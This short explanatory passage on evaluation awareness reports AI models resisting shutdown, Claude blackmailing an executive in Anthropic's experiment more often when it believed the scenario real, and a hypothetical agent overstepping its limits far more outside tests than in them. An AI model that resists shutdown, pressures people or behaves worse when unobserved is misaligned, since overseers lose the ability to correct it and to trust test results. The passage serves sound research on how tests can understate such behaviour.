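All of these rates come from tests, and models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 33 percent of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller number of failures after an advance warning, the figure was 89 percent.

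A model that suspects it is being tested can seem more or less dangerous than it is. It may seem more dangerous if it takes a shutdown message for a puzzle and resists in order to solve it. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude threatened the executive much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. Bose tested what happens when a model knows which experiment it is in. gpt-oss-120B had to judge the length of lines after several others had given the same wrong answer. It never repeated their answer unless the prompt named the famous psychology experiment on conformity, and then it did so 83 percent of the time.

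A low rate of overreach in tests is therefore less reassuring if the model nearly always suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 50 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of test runs, testers will see a rate of about 3 percent (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 50). In ordinary use, the agent would overstep half the time if nothing made it suspicious.
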